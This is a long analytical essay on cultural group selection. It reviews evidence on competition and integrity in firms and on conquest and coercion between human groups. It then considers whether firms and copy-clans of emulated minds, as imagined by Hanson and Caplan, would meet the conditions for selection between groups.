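All four results point in the same direction, but none shows selection. In the game, the extra rule made generosity profitable. No pair went out of business, and players couldn't copy a successful pair because partners and rivals changed every round. A German worker whose attitude changes after she changes jobs has probably picked up the norms of her new workplace. That fits the theory's claim about newcomers, but it doesn't explain how the workplace came to have those norms.

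Henrich's explanation is that firms whose employees worked well together survived and other firms copied them. Francois argues similarly in the University of British Columbia's *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* that employers who can't get staff to cooperate will probably lose to those who can. Managers might also have encouraged teamwork as soon as new rivals appeared, without any firm failing. Critics of group selection would expect this, because everyone in a threatened firm has a selfish reason to keep it in business.

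### Advertised values and everyday norms

If integrity helps firms compete, firms with more of it should perform better. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, tested this in two ways. They first read the websites of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The 2013 version of the paper reports that 85 percent of the websites had a section on culture and values. The most common value was innovation, followed by integrity and respect. None of this was related to how well the companies performed, presumably because a dishonest company can list integrity on its website as easily as an honest one.

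Guiso and colleagues then obtained surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American firms, including two questions about whether managers were trustworthy and ethical. The answers did predict performance. Where employees' ratings were one standard deviation higher, the firm's stock-market value relative to its assets was 0.19 standard deviations higher, and its profitability was 0.09 standard deviations higher. Well-paid employees may rate everything favourably, so they also controlled for answers to unrelated questions, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. The association remained, but performance could be affecting the ratings, since managers of a growing firm can keep promises about pay and jobs that managers of a shrinking one have to break.

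Guiso and colleagues explain the advantage with the example of a firm known for excellent customer service. Any employee can save effort by being slightly less helpful, and one lapse won't ruin the firm's reputation. A court couldn't punish him, because nobody could prove that his service was a little below standard, but his colleagues can see what he is doing and shun him. Guiso and colleagues think this works only if senior managers follow the rule too, which would explain why employees' opinion of those managers predicts the firm's results.

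Firms listed on the stock market scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private firms, and listed firms with a large shareholder scored lower still. Guiso and colleagues suggest that investors are slow to recognise the value of integrity, so managers who focus on today's share price invest too little in it. If so, this is a problem for the idea that markets spread integrity, because many successful firms sell shares to pay for growth, and doing so could weaken the norm that helped them succeed.

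Graham, Grennan and colleagues (2022), in *Corporate culture*, surveyed 1,348 executives in North America. Ninety-two percent thought a better culture would make their firm more valuable, and 84 percent thought their own firm's culture needed to improve. In the 2017 version, 54 percent said they would abandon a takeover if the other firm's culture didn't fit. These are opinions, and executives who care about culture may have been more likely to answer, although Graham and colleagues found little sign of this when they checked. If the executives are right, competition has left most firms with a culture that lowers their value.

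Graham and colleagues also found that everyday norms mattered at least as much as stated values. They imagine two banks that both list integrity as a value. Staff at the first do only what the rules require and hope to avoid an indictment, while staff at the second keep their word and speak up when a colleague doesn't. Both banks may obey the law on an ordinary day, but they will probably behave differently when something happens that the rules don't cover.

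They define an effective culture as one that gets employees to do what the firm's strategy requires. A lender whose strategy is to sell customers loans they can't repay could have a very effective culture in this sense.

### When dishonesty cuts costs

In 2004 the economist Andrei Shleifer argued that competition can spread conduct that most people condemn, such as child labour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brick costs 10 cents to make with adult workers and 8 cents with children, and that an owner would gladly pay 2 cents a brick to avoid employing children. If he has no rivals and can sell bricks for 14 cents, he can employ only adults and still make a profit. Once a rival who employs children sells bricks for 9 cents, the owner has to match that price and loses a cent on every brick. He must then hire children or close, even if he is no greedier than before.

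Shleifer applied the same reasoning to bribery. A firm that bribes a tax official to reduce its bill can undercut a firm that pays in full. Executives who exaggerate their company's earnings can raise money more cheaply than those who don't. He still expected competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer. Richer parents can keep their children in school, and richer voters will pay for laws and inspectors. But this improvement comes through politics and family budgets, which the owner of the brickworks doesn't control.

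Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages and concluded that competition encouraged illegal leniency. Drivers want their cars to pass, and price restrictions often kept garages from competing by cutting prices. Garages with more local rivals passed considerably more cars, and they were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

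Mechanics in a garage of this kind may help and trust one another, and the garage gives its customers what they want. It harms the people who breathe the exhaust, who aren't party to the sale.

Industries may also develop dishonest norms. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with about 20 dollars at stake on each toss. Before tossing, some answered questions about their jobs and others about their leisure. The leisure group reported winning about 52 percent of tosses, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, while the job group reported about 58 percent. People from other industries didn't become less honest when reminded of their jobs.

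Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) extended the experiment to a larger group, including 768 bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, and found no such effect. The first bank may have had unusual norms, or the original result may have been a fluke. Cohn and his co-authors replied that banks that agree to such a test may be more confident in their staff's honesty, so they might not resemble other banks. Neither experiment shows that competition caused any dishonesty, since neither compared banks with more rivals to banks with fewer.

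In a much larger project, Huber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, then randomly assigned more than 18,000 participants to 45 of the designs. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results differed between designs by much more than chance would explain, so a single experiment is weak evidence about competition in general. That includes the Paris game, whose rule about rival pairs was one of many possible ways to make people compete.

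### Who can tell, and who can punish

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate how people in a firm treat one another from how the firm treats everyone else. Colleagues see each other's work and can shun a shirker, and when competition threatens their jobs they have a shared reason to do so. An outsider usually sees much less, and the firm's employees may all gain from deceiving her. Competition should therefore favour cooperation inside firms fairly generally, but honesty towards outsiders only where they can detect dishonesty and take their business elsewhere, or where the law punishes it.

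Used-car dealers work in one of the most competitive industries in the American survey, so Francois and colleagues would expect them to be relatively trusting. Nobody asked their customers how the dealers treated them, though Butler and colleagues' survey suggests that more trusting customers get cheated more often. Dealers and plumbers often face plenty of competition, but a car buyer may not discover for months that the gearbox was failing, and a plumber's customer may never know whether the boiler needed a new pump.

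Honesty can survive hard bargaining when the other side is well informed. A supplier that builds a special tool to make parts for one car model takes a risk, because the carmaker can demand a lower price once the tool exists. Fear of this can deter the investment. Felli, Koenen and Stahl, in *Competition and Trust*, studied such relationships in the German car industry and found that trust reduced the problem. Where suppliers trusted the carmaker more, the carmaker also made them compete harder. Suppliers deal with the same few companies for years and would notice a broken promise, so a carmaker has good reason to keep its word.

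Exposure to markets may also make people fairer to strangers. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* reviews experiments in small communities around the world, many of which used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People in communities more involved in markets tended to offer more, though one of the studies found only weak support for the link. In another comparison, the most trusting and trustworthy community was a rural American one, the only one in a fully market-based society. But such societies also have courts and police, so these studies can't show whether people learned fairness from trade or from the institutions that punish unfair traders.

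Detection can also come too late. In 2016 regulators fined the American bank Wells Fargo because its staff had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have asked for. Employees were under heavy pressure to meet sales targets, and the practice had gone on for years. The next year the bank suffered the largest fall ever recorded in a long-running survey of corporate reputations. It lost customers' goodwill only after journalists and officials uncovered what customers had mostly missed, and it stayed in business.

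### Why good firms do not take over

Even where integrity is profitable, it may not spread. Gwern argues that evolution requires variation, selection and replication, and that firms have only the first two. Firms differ greatly in efficiency, and bankruptcy removes some of the worst. But the best firms don't fill every industry with copies of themselves, as a successful strain of bacteria would. When a large firm spins off a division, the new company may lack whatever made its parent good, and the firms it buys tend to keep their own character. Gwern thinks this is because companies consist of people, who can't be copied like software.

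Whether a norm spreads depends partly on how accurately new firms copy it. Suppose ten firms have a cooperative norm and ten don't, and over the next decade the first ten found five new firms and the other ten found three. If every new firm takes after its parent, fifteen firms will have the norm and thirteen won't. If one of the five offshoots loses the norm, there will be fourteen of each. If two lose it, the norm will have become less common, even though firms with the norm founded more new ones.

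Gwern overstates the case by saying that firms cannot replicate at all. A restaurant chain can open a thousand outlets with the same menu, training and layout. The economist Steven Klepper found that in the early American car industry, companies founded by former employees of leading carmakers tended to outlast other newcomers, so they took something valuable from the old firms, though it may have been the founders' skill rather than the firms' norms. Many of these founders had also left because they disagreed with how their employers ran things, so their companies were partly attempts to do things differently.

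Franchising shows that copying works best between businesses with the same owner. Darr and colleagues (1995) studied 36 pizza shops in one chain with ten different owners. Shops learned from others with the same owner but not from those with different owners, although all of them sold the same pizza under the same name. Other researchers have found the same pattern in how management practices spread between factories. Restaurant chains seem to take advantage of this. They use independent franchisees to try new ideas and company-owned restaurants to spread and enforce standard practices.

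Most explanations point to practical advantages, such as a shared boss or shared vocabulary. The field experiment in *High-Fidelity Social Learning* suggests that people are also more willing to copy members of their own organisation. A Chilean charity hired 400 people to listen to recordings of its fundraisers and estimate how likely each was to win a donor. The workers then saw other people's estimates and could revise their own. They were sometimes told that these people came from their own university or college, sometimes that they came from a prestigious or a low-ranked one, and sometimes nothing about their institution.

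Workers were 17 percentage points more likely to move towards others' estimate when it came from their own institution than when the message named no institution. About three quarters of that increase came from workers who copied the estimate exactly. The prestige of another institution made no significant difference, which is surprising because theories of cultural evolution usually treat prestige as an important influence on whom people imitate.

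The experiment's result may not hold for norms in firms, because a number is much easier to copy than a norm about when to help a colleague, and because the organisation was a place of study, not an employer. But if people also copy habits more faithfully from colleagues than from competitors, firms would find it easier to stay different from one another, as group selection requires, and would be slower to adopt a rival's better norms. Integrity would then spread mainly when honest firms expand, and the lower integrity scores of publicly listed companies suggest that expansion can weaken it.

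## Where rivalry between groups rewarded conquest, extraction and coercion

Competition between groups favours whatever helps a group win, and groups have often won by taking land, food and labour from people against their will. A firm that cheats its customers may eventually lose them to a rival, but conquered people have no such choice, and their taxes may pay for the conqueror's next campaign. Hardly anyone in the debate over cultural group selection denies that groups have won this way. It is harder to explain why rivalry rewarded coercion in some places and bargaining or trade in others.

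### When the losers cannot leave

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that war produced states only where defeated people had nowhere to go. In most of the Amazon basin, villages stood at least 10 or 15 miles apart and fought for revenge, for prestige or to capture women. A beaten village could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before, so war scattered people instead of uniting them. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in 78 short, narrow valleys, hemmed in by mountains, sea and desert. Once they had filled the good land, they began to fight over it, and villages that lost had to pay tribute if they wanted to stay. The winners grew into chiefdoms, which conquered one another until a single ruler held each valley. Eventually the Incas ruled all of Peru.

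Suppose a defeated village grows 100 baskets of food a year and could grow 90 if it moved. A conqueror who demands more than 10 baskets will lose his subjects. If they have nowhere to go, he can take everything they don't need to stay alive.

A conqueror may also be able to make farmers grow more. Carneiro thought that farming villages rarely produce a surplus until someone taxes them, and that the first taxes supported rulers, soldiers and priests. But he also mentions Amazonian peoples who grew far more manioc than they ate once European settlers wanted to buy it, so trade could evidently raise output too.

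Carneiro called his account of Peru "admittedly inferential", and he had to extend the theory to cover other places. Chiefdoms arose along the Amazon, where no desert blocked escape. He argued that the flooded riverbanks were so much more fertile than the forest that losers preferred to submit and stay. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages near the centre of the territory, which had neighbours on every side, were larger than those at the edge and had more powerful headmen. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because almost any early state had natural barriers, unusually good land or close neighbours.

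Carneiro also claimed that no independent community had ever given up its sovereignty without outside pressure. Anthropologists used to cite the Classic Maya as peaceful state-builders, until archaeologists found murals of tortured captives and large defensive earthworks. That removes one counterexample to his claim, but war in the early years of a state doesn't prove that war created it. Later cross-cultural comparisons suggest that independent villages rarely fought wars of conquest. If so, something else must have produced the first chiefdoms, and Carneiro later proposed a way for simple ones to form without conquest.

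The idea that people are easier to exploit if they can't leave has better support. *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality* models groups in which a dominant individual takes a share of the resources and subordinates can move to another group. Inequality evolved faster when moving carried a greater penalty, and it reached higher levels when there were fewer groups or fewer routes between them. *The economics of early inequality* lists several reasons why mobile foragers tend to be equal, including that anyone can use the land, anyone can get a weapon, and people store little that others could seize. In the stratified societies that arose later, elites controlled access to land.

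### Rulers as racketeers

The sociologist Charles Tilly compared the rulers who built European states to gangsters. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges people for reducing it. Kings often did much the same when they provoked wars and taxed their subjects for defence.

Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince can hold off his enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but he collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the difference. One of his merchants pays 10 pounds for safe access to foreign markets while competitors abroad pay their own princes 15, so the merchant gains too. Lane thought the outcome would depend on who controlled the government. Citizens would want cheap protection, a king the largest possible surplus, and officials running the government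 themselves high salaries.

Tilly argues that competition between states made rulers who neglected war likely to lose their territory. To pay for armies, rulers needed taxes, and to collect taxes they needed officials, courts and police. They also had to disarm the lords who could resist them. Many of these institutions remained after each war, so rulers who only wanted to beat their rivals ended up building national states.

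Raiding was part of the same system. In the sixteenth century, cities sponsored pirates and lords protected bandits. Governments hired both in wartime and expected their own soldiers and sailors to live partly by plunder. Sponsors and raiders gained at the expense of merchants and villagers. Rulers had reason to copy the practice because hired raiders needed little pay and harmed the enemy. But when a war ended, unemployed crews often turned to piracy and discharged troops to banditry. Rulers suppressed private violence at home only gradually. The Tudors in England and Louis XIII in France tore down lords' castles and acted against their private armies, but most European monarchs did not have permanent professional forces far stronger than any domestic rival until the later eighteenth century. Their subjects then had fewer armed lords to fear, but the new armies fought larger wars abroad.

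Tilly admits that the essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name", and he limits it to Europe in recent centuries. Turchin's tests, described earlier, support a link between war and the growth of states, but they don't show whether those states worked like rackets.

### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

Rulers can force people to pay, but many people also fight for their group willingly. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated how such willingness might evolve. They created 20 groups of 26 people, each either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. An altruist gave up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02 that the group shared equally, so she got back less than a tenth of what she gave. A tolerant person gained 0.001 from each tolerant member of a neighbouring group, while a hostile person gained nothing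 from neighbours. Altruism and hostility were therefore both bad for the individual, and neither could have spread without the other.

Altruism and hostility could spread together because only people with both traits would fight. Choi and Bowles give the rules of war in their model in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. Suppose fighters make up 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, and relations between the groups have broken down. There is then a 20 percent chance of war. If war comes, the group with more fighters wins 60 percent of the time, and otherwise the war ends in a draw. Either way, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. If one group loses, half of its survivors also die, and the winners' children fill the empty places.

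The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the first, most people were tolerant and selfish, and about a quarter of meetings between groups were hostile. In the second, about two thirds of people were hostile altruists, and three quarters of meetings were hostile. The population sometimes switched from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

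People were worse off in the warlike state than in the peaceful, selfish one. If everyone were tolerant and selfish, each person would gain 0.026 from peaceful contact with neighbours. If everyone were a hostile altruist, each would gain only 0.01 (0.02 − 0.01), without counting deaths in war. A population of tolerant altruists would do best, with 0.036 each, but that state can't last in the simulation because selfish members of a group do better than its altruists, and without wars nothing offsets that advantage.

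Choi and Bowles's model doesn't show that generosity needs war. They deliberately left out another way altruism might spread, in which altruistic groups grow faster and send out more migrants than selfish ones. Their simulated people also couldn't punish free riders or choose partners by reputation, the usual explanations of peaceful cooperation. The traits in the model are genetic, and Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that genes for them exist. They add that teaching and experience can readily redirect or overcome people's hostility to outsiders.

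In the simulation, the process didn't require an implausible amount of killing. War killed 3.6 percent of the population per generation in the warlike state, less than a third of one estimate for early humans. Larger groups and more migration made hostile altruists rarer, because groups then differed less. Choi and Bowles also point to an experiment in Papua New Guinea, where people gave more to members of their own language group. They also punished ungenerous treatment of those members more severely when the offender was an outsider.

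### Spreading by making life worse

Competition could also spread a harmful institution without any fighting. Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman (2011), in *The Spread of Inequality*, simulated 100 sites, each able to support a small society. Five egalitarian and five stratified societies began on separate sites, and the other 90 sites were empty. In the stratified societies, people belonged to one of five classes, and the richer classes took their food first. When a society ran into trouble, 65 people left to settle an empty site and took its social system with them.

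The stratified societies filled the empty sites faster because their populations crashed more often. When food ran short in an egalitarian society, everyone went hungry and the population stopped growing. In a stratified society, the upper classes kept having children as before, so the population kept crashing. The worse conditions at home drove people to leave, which spread inequality to new sites.

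Once all the sites were full, stratified societies died out more often than egalitarian ones where harvests were steady, but less often where harvests varied. Suppose a drought leaves 100 people with food for 60. If they share it equally, everyone may be too weak to survive, but if the upper classes eat first, most of the deaths will be among the poor and the society will continue. Rogers and colleagues don't regard this as a benefit to the group, since some people survive because others starve.

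The result depends on migrants recreating the classes they left. Poor people who flee hunger might prefer to found a more equal society. Rogers and colleagues reply that migrations made up of a single class have been rare, and that they know of no evidence that migrants change their social structure on the way. They compared the model with 15 archaeological studies of how stratified societies spread. Two studies contradicted it, and Rogers and colleagues describe the rest as modest support. People in more unequal countries today are more willing to emigrate, but modern emigrants usually join an existing society, so this is weak evidence about how ancient societies spread.

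### What the slave trade left behind

From the fifteenth century to the nineteenth, traders shipped millions of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean. European merchants and American planters made fortunes, and some African rulers and traders profited by selling captives. Some historians argue that the trade sustained itself because rulers could exchange captives for guns and use the guns to take more captives, while rulers who stayed out of the trade risked being attacked.

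Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, compared the history of the slave trade with a 2005 survey of Africans. People from ethnic groups that had lost many members to the trade were less trusting, even of others in their own ethnic group. An earlier version of the paper reports that they also had less trust in neighbours, relatives and their local government.

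Slavers might have found it easier to raid groups that were already divided and suspicious. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore used how far from the coast a person's ancestors lived to predict how many people were taken from each group, since groups near the coast were easier to reach. They controlled for how far from the coast the person lives now. This method still assumes that the ancestors' distance affected trust only through the slave trade, although coastal peoples also had other early contact with Europeans. Nunn and Wantchekon tested this assumption in several ways and found no sign that it was wrong. The number of people taken from each group is also uncertain, because they estimated it by dividing national totals among ethnic groups.

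They then looked at people who no longer live where their ancestors did. These people have left behind the old area's government and laws, but not what their parents taught them. The comparison suggested that most of the effect comes from beliefs and norms that people carry with them.

Mistrust may have lasted because people copy their elders. In a simple model that Nunn describes in *History as evolution* (2021), some people make the effort to find out for themselves how best to behave, and the rest copy someone from the previous generation. Suppose nine in ten people copy, and it becomes safe to trust neighbours again. In the first generation after the change, 90 percent still behave as if trusting them were dangerous. In the fourth, about 66 percent do (0.9⁴).

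The result seems to conflict with research on recent civil wars, which found that survivors often became more cooperative within their communities. One possible reason is that the danger in a civil war usually came from an identifiable enemy, whereas in the slave trade acquaintances and even relatives sold some of the people who became slaves. Needing each other for defence gives neighbours a reason to cooperate, which they lack if they might sell each other.

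### Forced labour in the Andes

Spain conquered the Inca empire in the sixteenth century and adapted its labour tax, the *mita*. Between 1573 and 1812, villages in much of what is now Peru and Bolivia had to send men to work in the mines. Mine owners got cheap workers and the Spanish crown got its share of the silver. Because the Spanish imposed the system, its spread is no evidence of whether the villagers thought it worth copying.

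The *mita* applied only within a fixed area, so Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of its boundary. If neighbouring districts were alike before 1573, the *mita* is the most likely cause of a sudden difference at the boundary. Dell found that roughly two centuries after it ended, the *mita* still lowered household consumption by about 25 percent and raised the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points.

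Dell traces this to land ownership and public services. *Mita* districts had fewer large landowners and less schooling, and Dell reports that they now have poorer road connections and more subsistence farmers. According to MIT News, the areas outside the boundary often had haciendas, large estates with many labourers. Dell is therefore comparing two unequal systems, which doesn't show how well villages would have done without outside rule. People may also have moved across the boundary over the centuries. If the healthiest or best-educated families left the *mita* districts, their departure would explain some of today's gap.

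### When rulers had to bargain

The most common reply to examples like these is that rivalry between states also forced rulers to give their subjects something in return. Tilly himself argues that when people resisted taxes and conscription vigorously enough, rulers conceded legal rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies.

England is his main example. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live on income from royal property and levy taxes only for war. Several rebellions under the Tudors had little effect on how the country was governed. The revolution that began in 1640 had a much larger effect because many of the gentry joined it against Charles I. By the end of the century, the government was paying for its wars with a permanent national debt. During the Napoleonic Wars, taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income, almost three times the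 French level.

A government with an elected parliament could thus raise more money than an emperor. Tilly gives more ordinary reasons than consent for Britain's advantage. Britain relied less on expensive land forces, and taxes on trade were easier to collect than taxes on land. The new rights went mainly to people with property, and most English people couldn't vote until much later. Tilly also doesn't show that other countries adopted representative government because England's had proved stronger. England is good evidence that war can give subjects bargaining power, but weaker evidence that competition between states spreads rights.

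Another reply is that states that rely on force tend to break down. Carneiro noted that some early Peruvian states split back into chiefdoms, and perhaps into independent villages. In the simulation by Rogers and colleagues, stratified societies also crashed more often than equal ones. Tilly reports that the French crown's war debts had reached about eighteen years of royal revenue by 1715. Its failure to pay interest on its bonds had already helped turn wealthy Parisians against it during the Fronde, a series of mid-seventeenth-century revolts.

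But a coercive state can last a long time before it breaks, and another may replace it. The *mita* lasted 239 years. When the Inca empire fell, its subjects came under new rulers and still owed the labour tax.

Supporters of cultural group selection can also answer that none of this contradicts the theory, because people can cooperate closely in order to rob someone else. Turkana warriors, for example, punish cowards so that cattle raids succeed. Eighteenth-century Britain had stronger legal protections than most of Europe, and its ships carried more enslaved people across the Atlantic than any other country's. This answer works only if the theory is limited to explaining how people treat their own group.

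### What seems to decide the outcome

Several conditions might determine whether rivalry between groups is predatory or more cooperative, and people's ability to leave has the widest support. Carneiro's comparison of Peru and the Amazon, the model of inequality, and the contrast between mobile foragers and farmers all support it, though none tests it directly. The slave trade shows a limit, because empty land doesn't protect people from raiders who can catch them and carry them off. A similar question about leaving arises for an emulation that runs on its employer's hardware.

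A conqueror gains more from people he can force to work. Mining and plantation work suited coercion because an overseer could see how much ore or cane each worker produced. The studies by Dell and by Nunn and Wantchekon are the strongest available evidence about coercion, but they measure the harm it did and don't compare places where labour was easy to seize with places where it wasn't. The idea that easily seized labour made conquest more likely therefore remains a reasonable guess.

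Rulers treat people better when they need their willing help. Turkana warriors can refuse to join a raid, and English landowners could make taxes very hard to collect. This claim rests mostly on Tilly's essay and a few European countries. The better treatment also extends only to the people whose help the ruler needs. A king who could pay mercenaries with tribute from a conquered province had less reason to bargain with anyone, and in Choi and Bowles's simulation, willing fighters caused the deaths of their neighbours.

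The evidence is thinnest for the idea that groups become peaceful when they gain more from trade than from capture. Tilly notes that commercial countries such as Holland and England needed fewer tax officials relative to the money they raised, so their governments may have had to use less force at home. But in Choi and Bowles's simulation, the population spent long periods at war even though peaceful contact benefited every tolerant person. Trade can also make capture profitable, as merchants' purchases on the African coast did for raids inland.

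## Whether emulation firms and copy-clans meet the conditions for cultural group selection

Rivalry between groups spread cooperative norms only where groups had different norms and passed them on, the norms affected which groups did well, and outsiders could copy or join successful groups. The ability to copy minds would change all of these conditions, and some of the changes wouldn't favour selection between groups.

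| Condition | Human groups | Emulated minds | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ | Peoples differ more than neighbouring clans do | Copy-clans differ sharply in inherited traits, but firms that mix clans may hardly differ | Fairly sure, because it follows from copying |
| New groups keep the old norms | Firms and villages often lose them when they split | A copied team keeps all its habits at first | Fairly sure, for the same reason |
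| Groups often succeed or fail | Over centuries for peoples and years for firms | Possibly within months | Less sure, because it depends on open markets |
| Outsiders can imitate | By watching, borrowing and hiring | Perhaps only with permission or by theft | Unsure, because it depends on law and security |
| Members can leave | Sometimes | Only if the owner or the law allows it | Unsure, for the same reason |
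| Groups need willing members | Often | Owners could choose or alter minds to be willing | Less sure, because it depends on who controls copying |

### Clans that differ and firms that may not

In the earlier example of two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20, the overall share of cooperators rose to about 59 percent and then fell, because shirkers kept gaining inside the larger group. Suppose instead that the groups are firms, and each employs 100 copies of one person. Everyone in the first firm cooperates and nobody in the second does. Under the same rules, each worker leaves 1.4 successors in the first firm and 1 in the second. Cooperators go from 50 to 58 percent of all workers in one round and reach 94 percent after eight. Their share doesn't fall later, because the first firm has no shirkers.

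F_ST is 1 here, so the right-hand side of the condition for group selection is (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0. Any sacrifice will spread if the firm gains from it at all. If each cooperator gave up 0.4 instead of 0.1, the first firm would still outgrow the second, by 1.1 to 1.

Biologists study a similar case in clusters of cells. *Geometry shapes evolution of early multicellularity* (2014) presents a model in which some cells evolve to sacrifice their own reproduction, which can happen if the members of each cluster are closely related. According to *The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it* (2012), groups that start with fewer members differ more from one another, which weakens selection for selfishness. If each firm picked its founding workers at random and made equal numbers of copies of each, F_ST would average 1 divided by the number of founders. For selection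 to favor a sacrifice, its gain would then have to be more than 9 times its cost with ten founders and more than its cost with two, while any gain would be enough with one.

Most emulation firms would probably have many founders. Hanson expects teams to combine people with different ways of thinking and different sources of information, and clans to avoid putting two of their members in the same social setting. If both firms employ 50 copies of the cooperator and 50 of the shirker, F_ST is 0, and the cooperators' share falls from 50 to 48 percent in the first round.

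Firms could avoid this problem without relying on one clan by copying whole teams, which Hanson expects them usually to do. Suppose the original groups of 80 and 20 cooperators are two teams, and employers copy each team only as a whole. The shirkers still have easier lives than their teammates, but they no longer leave more successors. The overall share of cooperators rises to 53 percent in the first round, then keeps rising towards 80 percent. It can't go higher, because every copy of the better team includes its 20 shirkers.

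The small number of clans is a more serious limit. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects at most about a thousand scanned people to supply all the variety the economy needs, in clans of billions or even trillions. Competition could then select only among those people's dispositions, and it would reduce the variation among them. In the one-clan firm example, the variance in cooperation falls from 0.25 to 0.06 in eight rounds, because by then nearly everyone is a copy of the same cooperator.

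The 2007 post *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* disputes the claim that evolution is as hard to escape as gravity wherever competitors share limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. According to a later summary, selection has large cumulative effects only if inheritance is accurate, new members often replace old ones, and new variation keeps appearing. Copying emulated minds would meet the first two conditions far better than human life does, but a perfect copy adds no variation.

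### Copying a team that works

Hodgson and Knudsen's *The Firm as an Interactor* distinguishes replicators, the habits and routines that pass from person to person, from interactors, the firms that carry them and do well or badly because of them. A restaurant chain has to teach its routines again in every new outlet, but an emulation firm could copy a trained team along with everything its members know about working together, including things none of them could explain. Gwern says human firms lack this kind of replication.

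Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, which could supply some of the variation that identical copies lack. Suppose a firm makes a thousand copies of one nursing team. A subjective year later, some teams have a norm of staying late to brief the next shift and others don't. The firm keeps the ten best teams and makes a hundred copies of each. Every team began with the same minds, so the differences between them must come from their norms, their patients or luck.

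Selection among groups of emulations would come closer to a clean case of cultural group selection than anything in the history of human firms. But a manager would do the selecting, by whatever measure of performance she preferred. If she ran a hospital and counted discharged patients, the norm that spread might be to send patients home too early.

The firm would also have to replace its teams. Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries. At a thousand times human speed, two centuries take about ten weeks. The firm could restart from younger saved copies, but older workers would have to teach them any norms the team had learned since those copies were saved. Those norms would then pass from old to young with errors, much as they do among humans.

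### How fast groups would win and lose

In the New Guinea example, the ratio of clans with a useful norm to clans without it grew by a factor of 1.2 per generation, and the norm took about 600 years to spread from one clan in ten to nine in ten. If the ratio grew by the same factor every month among groups of emulations, this would take two years. With the factor of 1.4 from the example of the one-clan firms, it would take 13 months. Nobody knows the real factor for emulations, though near-subsistence wages would probably raise it.

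Selection that takes two years may still be too slow. Hanson notes that, if past eras are a guide, the age of emulations would last only a year or two before something else replaced it. A norm with a large advantage could spread in that time, but one with a slight advantage probably could not.

Selection also has to act on the group that has the norm. If a firm with workers from 200 clans fails, each of those clans loses a few members and has billions left. Inherited dispositions would therefore spread with successful clans, and learned norms with successful teams and firms. Hanson expects emulation firms to be larger than ours and to hold bigger shares of their markets, which would leave fewer firms competing.

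### Who may copy, and who may leave

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that cultural group selection depends partly on how much the people someone deals with overlap with the people she imitates. Villagers mostly learn their norms from the people they live and work with, but emulations might work with their team and learn from their clan. Hanson expects clans to coach their members through voices in their heads, using records of how similar copies have fared. Members of a clan would then behave alike in every firm, so firms would differ less from one another. The effect would be smaller in teams with unusual cultures, where he expects the clan's advice to be less useful.

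A firm that wanted a rival's norms could try to copy the rival's workers. Shulman expects a stronger incentive for piracy than any software creates today, because labour would make up so much of a firm's costs. Hanson thinks that some emulations would let anyone copy them, but that most would fear theft of their minds, because it could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. A successful team's habits could spread very quickly if security were poor, but would spread only as far as its owner wanted if security were good. A thief, however, would have no reason to adopt the norms that had made the team want to work for its previous owner.

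Leaving would be even harder. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and calls someone a slave if another person owns all three. To be free, an emulation would also need control over the hardware she runs on and over the making and deletion of her copies. A human worker who resigns takes her body and skills with her, but an emulation can leave only if somebody sends her file to another machine and pays for it.

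Even if she got away, her employer might keep an older copy. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save one at least every five subjective minutes. If workers left a human firm because it treated them badly, the firm would shrink until it found replacements. An emulation firm could restore copies saved before the trouble began and stay the same size. Human migration puts pressure on a bad group partly by shrinking it, and this pressure would disappear unless the law gave workers control over their saved copies.

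Hanson argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning emulations. In the earlier case of the contract lawyer, hardware costs 10 dollars a day and she needs 15, including hardware, for a life worth living, so an owner who pays only for the hardware saves just 5 dollars a day. But this doesn't show that ownership would be rare, because if many owners competed, the price of legal work would fall towards 10 dollars a day and free lawyers who held out for 15 would lose their jobs.

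Caplan expects humans to own emulations from the start. According to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, Caplan thinks most people would not see emulations as human and that the law would reflect that view. Caplan writes on Econlib that treating emulations better would cost more and more as their economy grew, so he sees little reason for human control to end. Hanson says he finds no basis for the claim that all emulations would be slaves. The disagreement is mostly about future law, and the economics of copying can't settle it.

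### Selective breeding

Caplan also compares emulations to farm animals bred for docility. A farmer can produce calm cattle by breeding from the calm ones, without the cattle learning a rule or punishing aggressive bulls, and without several herds competing. An employer could do the same by testing a thousand scanned people, choosing the one who most reliably helped colleagues even when it left her worse off, and running a million copies of her. Cooperation would become universal in that workforce in one step, whatever F_ST had been before.

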